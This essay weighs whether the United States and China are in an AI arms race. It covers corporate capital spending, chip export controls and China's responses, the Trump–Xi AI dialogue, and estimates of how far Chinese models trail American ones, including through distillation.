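American companies are spending at an unusual rate. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a 2026 count in Tom's Hardware. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts American technology companies' AI commitments at over $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, which looks too high for 2025.

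A rise of 77 percent is far above the 8 percent a year that Miller required for a joint military build-up. But Miller counted military spending and personnel, while most of this money is for data centres that companies use to sell services. The companies would have reason to build them even if China had no AI industry, because they also compete with one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, went further and argued that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

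Chinese AI companies have much less computing power and revenue than American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign in 2025 of a large Chinese state project to build AGI.

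None of these figures covers either government's spending on military AI, which matters most for the definition. The build-up by American companies easily passes the first test, but it isn't a build-up by a state.

### Does each government react to the other?

American leaders often say that they are racing China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several examples. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", made global dominance its main goal. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems, and said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024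 a congressional commission had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

The government's actions are better evidence than its leaders' statements, but they often have more than one explanation. The Action Plan called for less regulation to beat China. It also called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, which has no obvious connection with China. An administration that disliked these rules might have cut them even without a foreign rival. Hegseth's order is stronger evidence of an arms race because it concerns the government's own military systems. It shows that he expected a race, but not that he was responding to a particular Chinese programme.

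The United States has reacted to China most directly by controlling exports of AI chips. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department extended these controls to the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this limit at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster. Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because officials think buyers there may pass them on.

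Export controls can change both countries' levels of arming in Richardson's equations, even though they don't add to America's AI. Suppose both countries have settled at a level of 2, with reaction coefficients of 0.5, and American controls double the cost of arming for China. China would fall to about 0.86, and the United States, with less to react to, would fall to about 1.43. But the controls might also give China a new reason to build. If they tripled its grievance from 1 to 3, both countries would return to 2.

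China's behaviour suggests that both effects are real. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a report that the developer Zhipu was behind schedule with its next model, and a source who thought the new rule could delay the model into 2027. Zhipu had originally expected to release it in November, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause of the delay.

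Chinese chipmakers are trying to replace American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were building their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Graylin adds that Beijing required companies to get its approval before buying H200s. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would want every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to have accepted less computing power for now to reduce its dependence on the United States.

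Companies and governments can also want different things. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Counting those applications as a Chinese state build-up would make China look much more determined than its government's purchasing rules suggest.

Beijing's diplomatic response to the November rule was restrained. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised to retaliate if the United States enforced the rule. The next day, President Xi Jinping welcomed Donald Trump with a hug at the airport. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and should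 avoid restricting rare earths again.

Both governments are therefore reacting to each other, but the clearest reactions concern the supply of chips and minerals. There is much less evidence that either builds more military AI whenever the other does.

### Do they want the same thing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China's leaders mainly want AI to modernise the economy. The government's AI+ Initiative promotes business use of AI, and a 2024 resolution on reform aims to meet economic and social goals and to overcome China's dependence on foreign technology. Most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was close, and the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target.

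Commentators on China still held a similar view in 2026. In ChinaTalk's July discussion *Kimi and Xi*, host Jordan Schneider said that practically all the Chinese policy documents treated AI as a normal technology that should be cheap and widely available. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China didn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow", which means working hard to catch up in chips while expecting to do best in applications.

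These goals could change quickly. Schneider warned that his reading might be badly wrong within three months if Chinese leaders became convinced that AI was dangerous or decisive. A country that spreads AI through its economy also trains engineers and builds power stations and chip factories, which it could later use to pursue AGI. Published plans can also mislead, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed. But a secret project to build AGI would need a very large number of advanced chips, and China is short of them.

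| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually fast build-up | Yes, by companies; unclear for military AI | Much smaller, by companies; unclear for military AI |
| Reaction to the other side | Chip controls, and a military order that cites a race | Its own chips, limits on buying American ones, threats of retaliation |
| Goal | Global dominance in AI | AI throughout the economy, and less dependence on others |

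The evidence fits a contest between the two governments over chips, alongside a commercial boom that is much larger in the United States. It would fit an arms race better if each government sharply increased its spending on military AI after news of the other's progress, and much worse if chip controls stayed the same regardless of what China did.

### Talks between the two governments

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The countries had also agreed to set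 up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Commerce Department had announced its new chip rule three days before the meeting.

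Talks don't rule out an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen agreement limits what the two armed forces may let AI do, but not how much military AI they may build. An agreement to limit training or chip purchases would be better evidence that the governments were restraining themselves. Still, the talks weaken the claim in James Lewis's essay for CEPA that neither side is willing to enter security negotiations.

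### The dispute over the name

Lewis also notes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. He thinks AI is a software tool that people can't easily make lethal. Pascal and Hwang made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019). They expected AI to improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future.

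This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Arbel and Tokson, who also reject the idea of a race, report that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Governments can compete over weapons that use AI even if AI is not itself a weapon. Lewis is more convincing when he says that profit drives most of the industry, though even he accepts that China believes it must surpass the United States.

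An arms race doesn't need a finish line. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War without agreeing on a number that would end the contest. Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line and AI doesn't have one, which is a good objection to comparing AI with the race to the Moon but not to calling it an arms race.

Arbel and Tokson's better argument is that a lead in AI brings little lasting reward because knowledge spreads. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that if the United States goes faster, China may speed up too as a result.

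Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades because the technology depends on expensive factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A lead in AI would be more likely to last if AI comes to depend more on chips, which are hard to copy, than on ideas, which are easier to copy. A lead could also last if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, although Arbel and Tokson think diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would let a rival catch up.

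Graylin objects that the two countries are pursuing different goals. He compares them to players in a stag hunt, in which the United States chases the stag (superintelligence) alone while China catches hares (practical uses of AI). But part of his case depends on an estimate that China trails by only two to three months, and most other estimates are at least about twice that. If the United States has a larger lead, its chip controls may be working better than he believes.

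The case for a real race starts with how much the winner might gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the ability to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to keep a healthy lead, partly to have time to make the technology safe. On this view, China's published plans, which are about factories, matter little because its leaders would want superintelligence as soon as they understood what it could do. By then it might be too late for the United States to respond.

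The best reply is that nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that the United States would have to use its temporary advantage to conquer China, disable it or threaten it with annihilation. A government that doesn't intend to do any of these things would gain much less from being first. But Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that the United States might need the lead to stop someone else from doing them.

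*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory paper from RAND, supports the view that the two countries are in an arms race, under some assumptions. Root first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The incentives to compete get stronger when Root repeats the game, adds "wonder weapons", or allows a first strike.

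Graylin expects repetition to have the opposite effect, because players who meet again can reward cooperation and punish cheating. The disagreement may come from how much a cheater can win. If China breaks an agreement this year, the United States can normally punish it next year. But if cheating could produce a weapon that ended the contest for good, the other side might never get the chance to punish it, so the threat of punishment would not deter anyone.

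Root's model also assumes that two states are racing towards AGI, so it can't show that China is in such a race. When he adds a growing risk that AI will harm both countries, the model can favour cooperation, much as Abraham and colleagues found.

American officials make a more practical case. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against attackers who use dangerous Chinese models to break into computers. That threat is a good reason to want strong American defences, but they don't require a race to superintelligence. A bank can defend itself with the best model available now, and may be safer if no one has released a stronger one.

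### Can talk of a race start one?

If American leaders say often enough that China is racing, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. This can lead to a *security dilemma*, in which each country takes steps to protect itself, the other sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure.

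Richardson's equations show how exaggeration could do this. Suppose each country reacts to what the other has with a strength of 0.5, and both have settled at a level of 2. If each then starts to believe its rival has 2.4 times as much as it really does, the strength of its reaction is in effect 1.2, and the build-up has no limit. If only the United States exaggerates, its level rises to 5.5 and China's to 3.75. China would then have nearly twice as much as before, which Americans could take as proof that they were right to worry. Something similar may have happened with the missile gap, when American experts greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

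So far, though, talk alone doesn't seem to have had this effect on China. Pascal and Hwang report that presidential candidate Andrew Yang was already saying in 2019 that the United States might be losing the "AI arms race". About six years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still found no large Chinese state project for AGI. China has responded more clearly to the chip controls than to the speeches. But the speeches may have made the controls easier to pass, in which case talk contributed indirectly.

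Talk of a race may have more influence on domestic policy. Technology lobbyists used it to argue for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and OpenAI has used it to ask for energy infrastructure and access to copyrighted data. Companies that want these things anyway have reason to cite China, so a policy that officials justify by the race isn't necessarily a result of it. If Congress rejected a rule when lobbyists mentioned China and accepted the same rule when they didn't, that would be good evidence that the talk matters, but such clear comparisons are rare.

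In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and people told her that the lead should be larger, whatever its size. She thinks the fear of losing to China is more psychological than technical, because people treat China as if it had already achieved its ambitions and turned its resources into useful capabilities. Her evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, but if she is right, neither a bigger lead nor better measurements of it will make the United States more willing to slow down.

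### If American developers slowed down

In his September essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. By that reasoning, if China is seven months behind, American companies can slow down by about seven months. A December 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that they could slow down by more, because Chinese developers depend on American progress and would slow down too.

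The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. It puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't "draft", which means following the leader closely, as cyclists do to stay out of the wind. The best-known form is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies can also wait for training materials to become cheaper, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, or steal secrets.

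The first number comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds an average gap of seven months between the release dates of comparable models. The second uses work by IFP. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about half, or 6.5 months. The ChinaTalk author thinks all forms of drafting together reduce it by slightly more. Adding 6.5 to the observed seven months gives 13.5.

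Other estimates of the present gap are fairly close. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint US-British government assessment that put Moonshot's Kimi K3, probably the best Chinese model at the time, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months and quotes one expert who thinks it could almost double without distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may widen to as much as nine months.

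Suppose American companies stopped improving their models while Chinese companies continued at the speed they could manage alone. Based on the present gap alone, China would take the lead after seven months. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, Chinese companies could get close to the best American model in that time by copying, but they would then have no better model to copy. Working on their own, they wouldn't pass it until 13 or 14 months after the American companies stopped.

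The article considers two milder policies. One limits the computing power that companies can use, or their use of AI to do AI research. The author expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If having 16 times as much computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. Halving American computing power would therefore reduce that lead to just under ten months.

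The other policy makes companies test finished models for longer before releasing them. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to copy. The best American models would stay about as far ahead as before, although customers couldn't use them yet. Companies could keep developing more capable models in private, so this policy isn't pacing. The author concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China.

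The weakest part of the estimate is the value of drafting. IFP had to rely on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. That large improvement doesn't show how many months a company saves when it builds a model near the frontier. IFP's result of 6.5 months (13 less 6.5) is close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed. But the match doesn't confirm IFP's assumptions if IFP chose them with the observed gap in mind.

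It also matters whether drafting wins back a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap, and the same evidence supports both. If American companies gave up three quarters of their computing power, their lead from computing power would fall to 6.5 months. If drafting still won back 6.5 months, China would catch up, but if it won back half the lead, the United States would stay about three months ahead.

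American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If these measures work, the gap should widen towards 13 months even if nobody slows down. But China would then lose less from an American slowdown, because it would already be working alone. Counting those six or seven months both as a larger American lead and as progress China would lose in a slowdown would be double counting.

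tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States. They include the help that Chinese researchers get from American models in the second group. That help makes the two groups hard to keep apart. If a Chinese company copies a model that is good at programming, it can use the copy to do its own research faster, even after the Americans have stopped. It could then pass them well before 13 months.

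The chip rule might reduce that danger. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters abroad provide about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. If the rule stopped half of all rented computing power, China's supply would be more than five months further behind by the end of 2028, or a little more than a month for every tenth stopped. But nobody knows how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule also exempts computing power used only for recommending content, which companies such as ByteDance could try to exploit.

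China's government might also change its plans if the United States slowed down. It could see a chance to take the lead and buy more chips, pay for larger data centres or make AGI a national goal for the first time. Or it could take the slowdown as a sign that the danger is real and become more cautious. ChinaTalk's estimates cover how fast Chinese companies can go with their current resources, so they can't be used to predict which response Beijing would choose.
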